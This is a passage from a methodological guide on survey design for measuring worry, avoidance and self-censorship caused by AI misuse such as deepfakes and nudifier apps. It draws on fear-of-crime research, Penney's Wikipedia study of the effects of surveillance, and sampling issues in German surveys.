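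The 35 per cent also combines two answers, "very" and "fairly" worried, so it would stay the same even if many people moved from one to the other. Averages over areas can hide changes too. Ditton and Farrall (2000), in *Fear of burglary*, warned that figures for a whole police force may miss a fall in worry in places with a burglary-reduction scheme, because rises elsewhere cancel it out. Assessors should publish the full spread of answers, and separate results for any group or place where they expect a change.

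### Events or a lasting state

The criminologist Mike Hough had already objected to counting episodes in *Worry about crime* (2004), a reply to an article by Farrall. He argued that anxiety, apart from acute attacks, does not consist of events that a person can place in time. He called it "a rumbling state of unease, often partly submerged, sometimes fully surfacing". If he is right, people answering a frequency question have to count something that mostly doesn't happen in separate episodes.

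Jana, the schoolgirl who deleted her beach pictures, might have been uneasy all spring about who had saved copies. Asked how many times she had worried, she could honestly say "once", "every day" or "I don't know". Hardyns and Pauwels left out the 31 people who answered "don't know" to any of the three questions. If people with constant unease are the least able to give a number, leaving them out removes some of the most worried people from the results.

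Jackson, Gray and Farrall accepted much of this in their article for the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies. They described two forms of fear: distinct episodes of worry, and a diffuse anxiety that seldom turns into a particular frightening moment. Episodes were more typical of people who lived in high-crime areas, had a lot of direct or second-hand experience of crime, and saw their neighbourhood as breaking down. People in safer places more often had the diffuse kind. Jackson and Kuha reported that people who had recently worried described a stronger effect on their quality of life than those who called themselves worried but had no recent episode.

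So frequency questions pick out people with more serious trouble, but the others may have some too, as Jackson and Kuha's data help to show. They analysed the 2006 European Social Survey, in which about 43,000 people in 23 countries answered the question "How often, if at all, do you worry about your home being burgled?" The options were "never", "just occasionally", "some of the time" and "all or most of the time". Everyone except those who said "never" was then asked whether the worry affected their quality of life.

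| Worry about burglary | Share of everyone | Of these, "some" or "serious" effect on quality of life | Affected, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just occasionally | 37% | 34% | 13% |
| Some of the time | 22% | 55% | 12% |
| All or most of the time | 6% | 83% | 5% |

Frequent worriers were much more likely to say that worry affected their lives. There were so many occasional worriers, though, that they made up about four in ten of all the people affected. An assessor who counted only frequent worry would miss them. (Most of them reported "some" effect, which may be slight. Only 3 per cent of occasional worriers called it serious.)

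Farrall's side of the argument is right on one important point, that nobody can turn "35 per cent are worried" into a statement about how often people worry, and Hough's is right that a low count of episodes doesn't prove that a population is at ease. Asking how worry affects quality of life helps with both problems, because people can answer the question whether their worry is occasional or persistent. The European survey's wording is a reasonable compromise for the same reason, but it sets no time period, and two people who worry equally often may choose different answers, one "some of the time" and the other "just occasionally".

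### A year, a month or a week

Even people whose worry comes in episodes may not be able to count them. Etopio and Berthelot tested this in January 2023 with 561 American adults from an online panel, whom they randomly assigned to four groups. They asked three of the groups whether they had felt fearful of crime in the past 12 months, a typical month or a typical week, and people who said yes typed in how many times. The fourth group, without first being asked this, chose from eleven frequencies ranging from "more than once a day" to "never". The researchers converted all the answers to times per year.

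| Wording | Fearful | Median times per year | Mean times per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past 12 months | 40% | 3 | 10 |
| Typical month | 42% | 36 | 57 |
| Typical week | 44% | 104 | 167 |
| List of frequencies | 61% | 12 | 94 |

The "year" wording gives an average of about four fearful moments per adult per year across everyone in the group, including those who felt no fear, and the "week" wording gives about 73. If each figure were multiplied by the adult population to get a national total, the "week" total would be about eighteen times the "year" total.

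Etopio and Berthelot attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to start from an available number and adjust too little. A person asked about a year starts from "once a year", and a person asked about a week starts from "once a week". They cite a Danish experiment in which researchers asked people whether they had washed their hands more or less than either three or 30 times the day before. The average answers were 10.9 and 18.1, respectively.

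Another theory is that people asked about a whole year assume the researcher wants only serious episodes. If so, they should have described their last episode of fear as more intense, but the groups did not differ significantly in this. The experiment also changed the wording along with the length of the period, asking one group about the *past* year and the others about a *typical* month or week. The word "typical" leads people to describe themselves in general, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap.

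The nearly constant share of people who said yes is also odd. Half of those who were fearful in the past year reported three occasions or fewer. People who are fearful that rarely should say no when asked about a typical week, so the share saying yes should have been far lower for the week than for the year, but it was slightly higher. Many respondents seem to have ignored the period and said whether they were the kind of person who fears crime, much as Hough would expect.

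Offering a list of frequencies raised the share of people who reported fear by half. Ten of the eleven options implied at least some fear, which may have made fear seem normal, and "never" came last. The list also wasn't preceded by a yes-or-no question that would have let people without fear skip it.

This experiment weakens the British "once a month or more" figure more than the others. That figure depends on people's counts over a year, and a different period might have produced a very different number. The figure of 15.5 per cent who had worried at all is safer because it depends only on the filter.

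### What people forget

Passing unease is hard to remember over a whole year. People forget minor episodes, which lowers the count, and include episodes from before the period began, which raises it. Farrall and colleagues mention a check on how accurately people reported eating chocolate. People said how many bars they had eaten in the past week, then immediately had a second, more searching interview, which showed that their first answers were about a fifth too high.

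Farrall and colleagues attributed only four of their 114 mismatches to memory. This is weak evidence that people remember episodes well, because anyone who had forgotten an episode before the first interview would probably omit it from both, and the answers would match.

A shorter period reduces forgetting but leaves fewer people to study. If 5 per cent of respondents worried in the past month, a survey of 1,000 would include about 50 such people. Any percentage among those 50, such as the share who were very frightened, would have a margin of error of up to 14 points either way. A sensible design would use the past year for the filter and the past four weeks for the count, and name the starting date. Assessors should group the counts into a few broad bands and give the median, because a handful of very large answers can greatly raise the mean, which was more than three times the median in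 the "year" group above.

Farrall and colleagues also suggested diaries, in which people record their thoughts about crime as they occur. Diaries kept by a small part of the sample would show how far to trust the larger survey's counts. Keeping a diary could also make people notice and dwell on their worry, so it should come after the main interview.

### Order, and worry that the interviewer causes

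Earlier questions in an interview can change the answers to later ones. Huang and Cornell (2016) randomly varied the order of questions about bullying for 5,951 middle-school pupils and found that one order could produce victimisation rates 45 per cent higher than another. An increase of that size would turn a rate of 20 per cent into 29 per cent. Those questions were about things that had happened to the pupils, and there is no obvious reason to expect answers about feelings to be steadier.

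The effect of question order can also differ between groups. In a randomised experiment on an American college campus in 2010, the order of questions about victimisation and safety made no difference to perceived safety in the sample as a whole, but its effect varied with students' sex and with whether they had been victims. An order that seems harmless on average could therefore distort the comparison between victims and non-victims, which an assessment of diffuse harm needs most.

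Asking about a new kind of misuse may create the worry that the interviewer is trying to measure. A respondent who has never heard of voice cloning has to learn what it is before she can answer a question about it. If the interviewer explains that a criminal can copy her daughter's voice and then asks how worried she is, she could reasonably answer "very". That answer shows how she reacts to the explanation, but not how worried she was before the interview.

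Asking how often people worried over the past year helps exclude worry that began during the interview, though people may still decide that they must have worried about something so alarming. The interviewer should begin with an open question, such as what, if anything, has worried the person about being online, and then name the misuse in one neutral sentence without an example. The filter question should come next, before any questions about incidents, precautions or laws. The open question will miss people whose worry didn't come to mind, so it gives a lower limit on how many people worried.

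An assessor can easily test whether question order affects the answers in a particular survey. A randomly chosen half of the sample gets the worry questions before the questions about incidents, and the other half gets them after. If the two halves differ by ten points, the report should give both figures. When a survey covers several kinds of misuse, interviewers should ask all the filter questions before any follow-up questions. Otherwise, people may notice that each "yes" leads to two more questions and start saying no.

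### "Fear", "worry" and "concern"

American surveys tend to ask about fear and British ones about worry. Williams and colleagues preferred "worry" because it is less intrusive, and some people are reluctant to admit to fear. Jackson and Kuha add that most people's feelings about crime are closer to worry than to fear. Both reasons apply to AI misuse, where people rarely see the person who might harm them.

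People may not notice whether a question says "fear", "worry" or "concern". Etopio and Berthelot's earlier study began with 29 long interviews about crime in a city in the western United States. Every interviewee used "fear" or a related word, 69 per cent used "concern" and 66 per cent used "worry". They often used these words for the same feeling within a few sentences. When the interviewer asked one man whether his fear was different from the anxiety he had mentioned, he replied that they were probably the same.

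The researchers turned the interviews into 36 statements and tested them on 305 people. They dropped 22 statements that overlapped too much with others and four that did not fit on one scale with the rest. The remaining ten include "Crime worries me in my day-to-day life" and "I can't relax because of the possibility of crime". Respondents rate each statement from "very untrue for me" to "very true for me", and their score is the average rating.

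Results from a second sample, of 360 people, were mixed. People who agreed with one statement were very likely to agree with the rest (Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency, was 0.945 out of a possible 1). But a standard test of whether all ten statements measure a single thing gave 0.124 (a good result is about 0.06 or lower). Across both samples, scores correlated at 0.64 to 0.72 with older scales of fear of crime. They also correlated at 0.44 with a general tendency towards unpleasant emotions, which means about a fifth of the variation in scores overlaps with that tendency. Someone with a high score may fear crime in particular or may be anxious about most things.

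Etopio and Berthelot conclude that separating fear, worry, concern and anxiety about crime may be unnecessary and perhaps impossible. Their interviews with 29 people do show that an assessor can't rely on the words to separate them. Even the seven interviewees in law enforcement used the words as loosely as everyone else. The differences that matter to an assessment are whether something happened at a particular time, whether the thought keeps coming back, and whether the person expects the harm to happen. An assessor can ask about these directly. "In the past four weeks, did you find yourself thinking about this when you didn't want to?" captures worry better than asking respondents to choose between "worried" and "concerned". Perceived risk needs its own question, such as how many people out of 100 like the respondent will experience the harm in the next year.

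The answer options should also let people report anger. Nine in ten interviewees mentioned feelings other than fear, and one woman who watched someone try to break into her car said that her heart raced because she was so angry. If a survey offers only degrees of worry, a woman who is furious about nudifier apps may choose "very worried" because no other option expresses how strongly she feels.

### Which question for which claim

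An assessor should start from the sentence they want to publish and ask about the same feeling over the same period. They can write that people "often" worry only if respondents answered a question about how often they worry.

| Claim to be published | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| This share of people are uneasy about the misuse | An overall-worry question, or a scale of several statements |
| This share worried about it in the past year | The filter question, with the year stated |
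| This share worry about it often | A frequency question covering the past four weeks, with answers in broad bands |
| This share were badly frightened | The intensity of the last episode, as a percentage of all respondents |
| This share expect it to happen to them | A perceived-risk question |
| Worry about it makes life worse for this share | A quality-of-life question, for everyone who reports either overall worry or an episode |

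Respondents should be able to reach the quality-of-life question in the last row through either the filter or the overall-worry question, because the filter alone would miss people with constant unease and the overall-worry question alone may miss people who had one very bad week. The quality-of-life question gives the most important figure for the harm total, since it leaves out functional fear. A survey with room for only three questions should therefore use these three and omit the count of episodes, whose answer depends most on the wording.

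## Measuring avoidance and self-censorship

People can usually say whether they are worried about AI misuse. It is harder for them to say whether they have given something up because of it, since they have to compare what they did this year with what they would have done if the misuse didn't exist, which nobody observed. Deciding not to take a photograph also leaves no record, unlike deleting one, which at least leaves a gap in an album.

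Lawyers know the problem from disputes over whether a law or surveillance programme has deterred people from lawful speech or reading, known as a "chilling effect". *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) quotes the privacy scholar Daniel Solove on the dilemma. If a court accepts people's own word that they were deterred, anyone can establish a chilling effect by claiming one, but if it demands independent evidence of what they would otherwise have said, they will often have none. An assessor of AI misuse also has to rely on people's own accounts, but asking for dates, amounts and reasons can make those accounts more believable.

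### Four kinds of change

A survey finding that people have "changed their behaviour because of deepfakes" could refer to any of four things. Some people take protective action, which means they continue the activity but add a precaution, such as agreeing on a family code word. Others practise avoidance, as Jana did when she left the swimming club. Avoidance is also self-censorship if people hold back pictures or opinions. Complete withdrawal means ending an activity or leaving a service, for example by closing an account.

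Assessors should record precautions, avoidance and self-censorship separately because people often choose one instead of another. A woman who makes her account private may then post more freely than before, so a fall in her public posts would overstate her self-censorship. A woman who closes her account has no privacy settings left to change, so if interviewers ask only about precautions, she will look like someone who has never thought about deepfakes.

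Some actions are both protective and self-censoring. Making an account private is a protective action for most people, but for an illustrator who needs strangers to find her work, it is also self-censorship. The interviewer can tell whether it is both by asking who used to see the pictures and who sees them now.

### The parts of a behaviour question

A sound question about behaviour covers a baseline activity, a change, a period, a reason and a loss. The wording below is for photographs.

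| Part | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline activity | "During 2025, about how often did you post a photograph in which people could recognise you?" | People who never posted count as having stopped |
| Change | "Since 1 January 2026, have you posted such photographs more often, about as often, less often or not at all?" | An old habit looks like a new restriction |
| Period | The dates in the two questions above | Changes from before the misuse began enter the total |
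| Reason | "What led to the change?" | Boredom and new jobs count as effects of AI misuse |
| Loss | "What, if anything, do you miss about it?" | A trivial change counts as much as a serious one |

The question should name a specific activity. Someone asked about "posting" in general may think of the jokes and football scores she still shares every day and forget that she no longer shows her face. The answer options should include "more often", partly to show that the interviewer isn't hoping for a particular reply, and partly because some people do post more. Interviewers should also ask anyone who has stopped how much she enjoyed posting at the time and whether she would start again, since people get used to a loss.

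A baseline doesn't help with opportunities that come up only once. If a woman turns down a nomination for the local council, or a fourteen-year-old decides against opening her first social media account, her activities are the same as last year's. Interviewers can identify both cases with a separate question: "In the past twelve months, did you think about doing something online or in public and then decide against it?" The answers will be less reliable, because some people will report things they considered only briefly. Asking whether the person had taken any step towards the activity or been invited to do it at least shows that the opportunity was real.

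### Leading questions and two-step questions

Many questionnaires include the reason for a behaviour in the question about it. The eight-question *Fear Of Crime Questionnaire* comes from Fast Track, an American research project on children's behaviour problems. Children first rate how fearful they are, then say yes or no to whether these fears have changed what they do. An equivalent question for AI misuse would be "Have you limited your posting because of deepfakes?"

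To accurately answer yes when asked whether they have limited what they post because of deepfakes, respondents must have posted more in the past, have cut back, and have done so because of deepfakes. Many people will say yes when only one of these is true. "Limited" can describe someone who has always been careful, and saying yes also makes a person sound sensible. The interviewer has also just suggested a respectable reason to people who cut back for a vaguer reason or for none they can remember.

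A two-step question separates a change in behavior from the reason for it. The interviewer first asks whether the person posts less than before, without mentioning AI. The interviewer then asks only those who report a change, "What led to the change?" They answer in their own words, and the interviewer asks "Anything else?" until they have nothing to add.

In this invented example, 1,000 people answer both versions, with the two-step question first, and 700 of them used to post recognisable pictures of themselves. The leading question is "Have you limited the pictures you post because of deepfakes?"

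| Invented respondents | Number | Said yes to the leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Post fewer pictures, partly or wholly because of AI misuse | 60 | 60 |
| Post fewer pictures, only for other reasons | 150 | 90 |
| Post as many as before, or more | 490 | 70 |
| Never posted such pictures | 300 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 320 |

The leading question would support the headline "One in three people limit their pictures because of deepfakes", but more than half of the 320 have not cut back at all, and another 90 cut back for other reasons, such as losing interest or starting a new job.

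The two-step question would also miss some people. Suppose only 25 of the 60 mention AI misuse unprompted, and the other 35 choose it from a list of possible reasons that the interviewer reads out. Some of the 35 will have forgotten to mention it, while others may have adopted it from the list. An assessor should therefore report a range, from 2.5 per cent for unprompted answers to 6 per cent with the list. The 60 people are also 8.6 per cent of the 700 who had any pictures to hold back, and this percentage better describes the effect on people who post.

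Open-ended answers take more work. A person who says "privacy" could be worried about an employer, a relative or a nudifier app, so the interviewer should ask what they mean. Two people should then sort the answers into categories independently and publish how often they disagreed.

The ratio between 320 and 25 comes from made-up numbers, so it can't be used to correct a real survey. An assessor can measure how much the wording matters by giving each version to a randomly chosen half of the sample. Even the two-step answers are only people's own explanations of what they did, and an assessor would need a comparison group to test them.

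### A tested scale of avoidance

The US National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the Justice Department, funded an unusually thorough attempt to develop questions about behaviour. For *Measuring Fear of Crime*, Rosenbaum and Baumer (1981) collected more than 500 existing survey questions about crime and interviewed 20 city residents at length. They then tested new questions on 275 people, mostly students in the Chicago area. Finally, they telephoned 154 residents of a Chicago neighbourhood with fairly high street crime, 161 residents of the suburb of Evanston, where it was lower, and 83 crime victims identified from police records.

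They tried 38 questions about behaviour, covering precautions outdoors, precautions at home, devices such as window bars, and what people did to secure the house when they went out. They wanted sets of questions that people answered consistently, so that the answers could form a single score. Only three questions survived. They concerned how often people:

1. stay out of certain areas when they are out in their neighbourhood at night
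2. keep away from certain types of people when they are out there alone
3. keep to certain streets when they are out there alone at night.

People who scored high on one of the scale's three questions tended to score high on the others (an alpha of 0.80). Scores were higher among women than men, and among people who were more concerned for their safety or thought there was more crime nearby. There is no evidence that this scale is reliable over time, although the manual describes its scales that way. The researchers left the three questions out of the follow-up interviews because of a mistake in preparing the questionnaire.

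The possible answers are "never", "sometimes", "quite often" and "always". Rosenbaum and Baumer objected to yes-or-no questions about precautions because a person who avoids a street once gives the same answer as one who avoids it every night. They asked 204 people, again mostly students, what percentage of the time each phrase meant. "Sometimes" meant about 40 per cent and "quite often" about 65 per cent, while "once in awhile" meant only 16 per cent. Assessors can use the four answers for online behaviour too, but should check the percentages again because these came from questions about precautions such as locking doors.

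The same form of question also suits online behavior. An assessor could ask, "When you post pictures of yourself, how often do you avoid showing your face?" or "How often do you post only where a small group can see it?" The figure of 0.80 would not apply to these new questions.

Choosing questions by how well their answers correlate is less suitable for measuring behaviour. Rosenbaum and Baumer recognised that people facing the same threat may take different precautions, which makes behaviours hard to combine into a scale. Someone who has deleted all her pictures has no reason to blur her face in them, so her answers will look inconsistent although she has responded to the threat more strongly than most. An assessor who keeps only the questions that correlate well could easily drop the one about leaving a service, even though leaving may be the largest loss. It is better to publish the results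 for each behaviour separately, even if they would make a poor scale.

Victims of robbery and assault saw more crime around them than non-victims and were more concerned for their safety, yet they scored no higher on avoidance. With only 35 such victims, the survey could have missed a moderate difference. Rosenbaum and Baumer suggested instead that victims had taken more drastic precautions, such as staying in after dark or arming themselves. If so, the scale has a serious gap, because a person who never goes out at night can't sensibly say which streets she takes. An online version would have the same gap for anyone who has closed her account, so the interviewer needs to ask about complete withdrawal first.

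The three questions also do not establish why people avoid something. A man may keep to certain streets because they have better lighting or fewer dogs. This matters more for estimating harm than for comparing neighbourhoods, because an assessor estimating harm has to say what people are avoiding.

### Wikipedia after the surveillance disclosures

Some researchers have tried to detect avoidance without surveying people. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), showing that the agency was monitoring internet communications on a vast scale. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, studied whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might look suspicious to a government.

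He took a list of terrorism-related words that the US Department of Homeland Security used for monitoring social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and found 48 matching articles. People had opened them about 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, using this model:

monthly views = *a* + *b* × (month number) + *c* × (0 before the disclosures, 1 after) + *d* × (months since the disclosures)

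Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the earlier trend, *c* is the sudden jump or drop in June 2013, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards. A brief scare would show up mainly in *c*, while a negative *d* would mean that readers were leaving month after month.

Average monthly views fell 19 per cent, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million after. In the model, views dropped suddenly by 995,085, but the trend did not change significantly. Penney then removed the article on Hamas, because two wars in Gaza had raised its views from about 72,000 in a normal month to 928,533 in November 2012 and 1.22 million in July 2014. Without it, the drop was 693,617 views, about 24 per cent of the May total, and earlier growth of 41,421 views a month became a decline of 26,092 a month. The evidence for a lasting effect therefore depends on leaving out one of the 48 articles. Penney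 had a good reason to leave it out, but the news could also have affected views of other articles.

Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15 per cent in the same month, so well over half of the 24 per cent drop may have been unrelated to terrorism or surveillance. Penney therefore compared the 30 articles that seemed most sensitive with articles on related but harmless subjects. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for articles about infrastructure, such as "Bridge", and 19 per cent for articles about security agencies. The fall for security agencies was not statistically significant. After he corrected for similarity between neighbouring months, the falls were 25 per cent for the sensitive articles and 7 per cent for the security agencies. The gap between these two groups was therefore either 7 or 18 points, depending on the calculation. A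 significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other do not show that the two falls differ.

Page views don't show why people stayed away. Penney asked 415 internet users to rate the 48 topics, including how likely they would be to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1, "very unlikely", to 5, "very likely". This was the highest of his four ratings, but still below the midpoint. He acknowledges that these people were not the readers in his traffic data. He also couldn't tell whether readers had found the same information elsewhere, or which countries they were in.

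The study became evidence in court when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA. Alan Salzberg, a statistician who gave evidence for the government, called Penney's method "deeply flawed, inappropriate, and likely biased" in the *Salzberg Declaration*. His main objection, set out in the *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019), was that the 48 articles, taken one by one, did not show rising views followed by an immediate and lasting drop in June 2013. He argued that Penney had hidden the differences between the articles by adding them together, and had made no adjustment for world events apart from removing the Hamas article. Penney, who gave evidence for Wikimedia, rejected Salzberg's analysis as flawed in the *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019).

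Salzberg's point about world events is serious. Two men bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013, two months before the disclosures, and an attack like that sends people to articles about terrorism. Some of the drop in June could be readers losing interest again. That loss of interest would also affect the sensitive articles more than those about bridges, so Penney's comparison groups don't rule it out.

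Other evidence suggests a modest effect. Penney describes a study of Google searches by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, who found that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent. Sören Preibusch, who studied searches on Microsoft's Bing, found changes in behaviour that faded quickly. The disclosures probably deterred some readers for a while, but the evidence for a permanent effect is weak.

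None of these figures can be used to estimate avoidance caused by AI misuse, because avoiding an article for fear of being watched is different from withholding a photograph that a stranger may alter. The research is more useful as a guide to method, particularly for misuse that begins on a known date, as with Grok on X.

### Scenarios and an experiment

In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), Penney later asked more than 1,200 people directly how they would respond to hypothetical scenarios, including surveillance by governments and companies and a law against cyberbullying. Women and younger people were more likely to say they would hold back. Some respondents said they would also hold back if someone else in their social network, rather than they themselves, had received a legal notice, which Penney calls a "secondary" chilling effect. This is the closest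 result in this research to Jana's situation, since she changed her behaviour because of what happened to a classmate.

By contrast, women's answers about the cyberbullying law suggested that they might share more if such a law existed. Researchers could not have detected this with a survey that only let respondents say how much they would hold back.

Scenario surveys are good for comparing threats, because everyone considers the same situation. They are a poor way to estimate how many people have changed their behavior. People can be wrong about how they would act, and saying they would be more careful takes no effort. The scenario also draws attention to a danger that respondents might not otherwise have thought about. An assessor can use a scenario survey to choose between possible warnings or laws, but shouldn't add its percentages to a count of activities that people have actually given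 up.

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a media researcher at Wayne State University in Detroit, used an experiment instead. She started from the "spiral of silence" theory, which holds that people who think their political views differ from the majority's are less likely to state them publicly (Wayne State, *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*). In a group of about 250 people, she reminded some, chosen at random, that the government monitors online activity. Everyone in the group then saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and said how willing they would be to comment on it, share it or like it. Among people who had received the reminder and thought surveillance was justified, those who believed most others disagreed with them were less willing to engage with the post.

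Random assignment partly solves the problem of the unobserved alternative. Nobody knows what a particular participant would have said without the reminder, but the average response of those who didn't receive it estimates what the others would have said on average. The result is narrow, though. It depends on people's opinion of surveillance as well as on the reminder, and dividing 250 people by both leaves small groups. Stoycheff also measured what people said they would do about one invented post, a few minutes after the reminder. She tested the effect of the reminder, not of surveillance itself. Participants in both groups had lived through the Snowden disclosures, so both groups would have included any people who had already stopped speaking out because of them.

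A similar experiment on AI misuse could record an actual choice. Researchers might tell half the participants about nudifier apps, then invite everyone to add a photograph to a profile that other participants can see. Comparing how many people in each group add one would show how much the warning affects posting. Because the warning is meant to cause worry, researchers should exclude anyone likely to find it distressing, explain the purpose afterwards and delete the photographs.

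### Traces of behaviour

Online services' records could make up for some of the weaknesses of memory. They show how many pictures a person posted each month, when she deleted the old ones and the day she made her account private. If a respondent says she "more or less stopped" posting in the spring, the record might show a fall from ten pictures a month to two, beginning in January. Platforms could also publish weekly totals by age and sex, such as the number of accounts women under 25 had made private. A sudden rise after a well-publicised case would be good evidence that something had changed.

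The totals need this kind of breakdown because opposite changes cancel out, as may have happened in X's figures during the Grok episode. Researchers also have to know what the record counts. Penney's figures were for page loads, so one person opening an article ten times counted the same as ten people opening it once. A person who moves from public posts to a private group chat will seem to have stopped sharing pictures, although she may be sharing as many as before.

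Digital traces, such as deleted photographs or a switch to a private account, don't show why someone acted. People delete photographs after a break-up, before a job interview or because they dislike how they looked. A platform may also make thousands of accounts private by changing a default setting. Nor can researchers tell from the traces whether an account's owner is a victim. Traces are most useful for checking the dates and amounts people report in surveys, while the surveys are needed to learn their reasons. Traces can't record a picture that someone considered posting but didn't, and a survey will record it only if she mentions it.

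To link survey answers to account records, researchers can ask respondents to download their account history and share part of it. Those who agree are likely to be less worried about privacy than those who refuse, so the shared records may leave out the most fearful people. Everyone should therefore answer the survey before being asked to share records, so that the assessor can compare the answers of people who shared them with those of people who didn't.

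Privacy also limits what researchers should collect. A woman who deleted her photographs to keep them from strangers has good reason to object if a research team wants copies. The team needs only monthly counts, which software on her device can produce without sending any images, captions or names. She can't consent on behalf of friends who appear in the pictures or wrote the comments, so researchers should leave out their data. Counts can also identify people. In a class of thirty, classmates would recognize a girl reported to have deleted 214 pictures in the week after an incident. Researchers should combine small groups before publishing and delete the individual records once they have checked the results.

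## Choosing whom to ask and separating victims from non-victims

An assessor has to find respondents in a way that doesn't depend on the activity they may have given up. A survey run on Instagram, for example, would reach almost nobody who has given up Instagram, and those are the people who have lost the most. The assessor then has to separate victims from non-victims among those who answer, because only the losses of non-victims count as diffuse harm.

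### Random samples, panels and networks

For a random population sample, researchers draw names by chance from a list of nearly everyone. Leitgöb-Guzy and Bieber report that for LeSuBiA, the German victimisation survey, researchers selected 280 places from the national register of municipalities, then asked the registration offices there for the names of residents aged 16 to 85. Such a list includes women who have closed all their online accounts as well as those who post every day. It leaves out people with no registered address, and the researchers could not include people in prisons or nursing homes.

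Many more people are missing because they don't take part. LeSuBiA's response rate was 24.7 per cent, although interviewers offered 25 euros in cash and the fieldwork was extended from twelve months to eighteen. The researchers weighted the answers to match official statistics on characteristics such as age, sex and education. Weighting can't correct for characteristics those statistics don't record, such as a fear of talking to strangers. Suppose 30 per cent of participants had cut back on posting, but 40 per cent of non-participants had. The true figure would be almost 38 per cent, but the researchers couldn't tell that from their data.

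A commercial panel is much faster. It consists of people who have signed up with a polling company to answer online questionnaires, usually for small rewards. The company invites members until it has the right mix of ages, regions and so on. For Marketagent's *Dickpics* (2025), a survey about unsolicited sexual pictures, the Austrian company questioned 500 women in a week. It called the sample representative and the selection random, but it could select only from people who had already joined its panel. eco's *Deepfakes* (2026) also uses the word "representative", for a survey of German adults by YouGov, which has its own online panel. (Some 28 per cent expected someone to make damaging or abusive AI content about them within five years.)

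Online panels miss people who don't like giving their details to websites. People who have withdrawn from online life because of AI misuse are likely to be among them, so a panel can closely match the population on age and region and still include too few of the people an assessor most needs to survey. The usual margin of error doesn't account for this, because it assumes a random sample of the whole population.

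Some groups are too small for either method. A random sample of 1,000 adults might include one local councillor and no investigative journalists. Researchers often reach these groups by asking organisations to pass on a survey link and participants to forward it to others, which is called snowball sampling. They can't calculate a response rate because they don't know how many people saw the link. People who have suffered abuse also have more reason to answer a survey about it.

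A sample that doesn't represent the population can still suit a particular question. For HateAid's *Angegriffen & alleingelassen* (2025), researchers at the Technical University of Munich questioned 1,114 politically engaged people in Germany, two thirds of them politicians. They included activists, academics, journalists and others to learn whether seeing abuse of other people affects those who might later run for office. About 58 per cent had experienced online hostility themselves. That percentage can't be applied to German politics as a whole, but the sample included more than 400 people who had not been attacked, and researchers could examine their behaviour separately.

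### People who have already left

*Social Media, Desinformation und Deepfakes* (Rohleder, 2026), a presentation for the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports that 89 per cent of internet users aged 16 and over use social media, but only 72 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Advertising for respondents on social media would therefore miss one internet user in nine, and more than a quarter of the older ones. Many of the people missed will never have had an account, so they have given nothing up. Missing the few who left because of AI misuse is a bigger problem, because their avoidance is what the assessor is trying to measure.

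In this invented example, 850 of 1,000 adults use social media, 100 have left it and 50 never joined. AI misuse has led 85 current users to post less and 20 former users to leave. A survey of people recruited on the platforms would estimate that 10 per cent had cut back or left, close to the true figure of 10.5 per cent for all 1,000. But it would miss all 20 people who left because of AI misuse, and they probably lost more than most of the 85 who post less.

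Assessors who sample from a register or from telephone numbers can still miss people who have left a platform, because many surveys begin with "Do you use social media?" and skip the remaining questions for anyone who says no. The interviewer should ask whether the person has *ever* had an account, and put the questions about change to everyone who has. Offering a paper or telephone version also helps, since some people who left a platform will distrust an online form.

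Surveys that recruit from lists of people in public life can miss those who have left it or decided not to enter. A woman who has given up journalism may drop off her union's mailing list, and one who turned down a nomination won't be on the list of candidates. An assessor could reach them through their former unions and the local parties that approached them. Ideally, these organisations would send the invitations themselves so that the researchers don't receive the names.

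Age limits also exclude younger pupils. LeSuBiA starts at 16 and many other surveys at 18, so they exclude a fifteen-year-old whose classmates use nudifier apps. An assessor can reach pupils by selecting schools at random and then classes within them. However, thirty pupils from one class will provide less information than thirty from different schools, because a single incident may have affected the whole class.

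### Four classes of respondent

Non-victims range from a girl whose best friend appears in a fake nude to a man who once read a headline about AI misuse, so an assessor should divide them into three classes.

| Class | Who belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Someone whom others have depicted, impersonated, deceived or threatened | The girl whose class photo a student turned into fake nudes |
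| Knows a victim | A non-victim with a friend, relative, colleague or classmate who is a victim | Jana, her classmate |
| Has heard of cases | A non-victim who knows no victim personally | A councillor who read about the audit of parliamentarians |
| Unaware | Someone who had not heard of the misuse before the interview | A man who has to ask what a nudifier app is |

Three questions are enough to sort respondents: whether the misuse has happened to them, whether it has happened to anyone they know personally, and whether they had heard of it before today. The German civil-rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF, 2021) combined the first two in a survey about online hate. It asked whether the respondent "or someone in their circle of friends or acquaintances" had been a victim, with separate answers for "myself" and for someone else. This saves time, but respondents should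 be able to choose both answers if both apply.

The word "victim" weakens that question because people have to decide whether it applies to them. LeSuBiA's researchers avoided such labels and asked about particular acts, such as whether anyone had slapped the respondent with an open hand. The term "digital violence" has the same problem. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Digitale Gewalt* (2026), 80 per cent of women in a German survey regarded making and spreading intimate depictions without consent as violence. Some of the other 20 per cent might truthfully say they had never experienced digital violence, even if someone had done this to them. It's better to ask whether anyone has made a nude or sexual image of the respondent without her agreement.

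Like other questions about incidents, these should come after the questions about worry and behaviour. The exception is the question about whether respondents have heard of the misuse, which has to come as soon as the interviewer has named it, because by the end of the interview everyone will have heard of it.

The unaware class also provides a check on the questionnaire. People who have never heard of deepfakes can't have cut back because of them. If a tenth of this class say they have, the question is producing false answers, probably in the other classes too.

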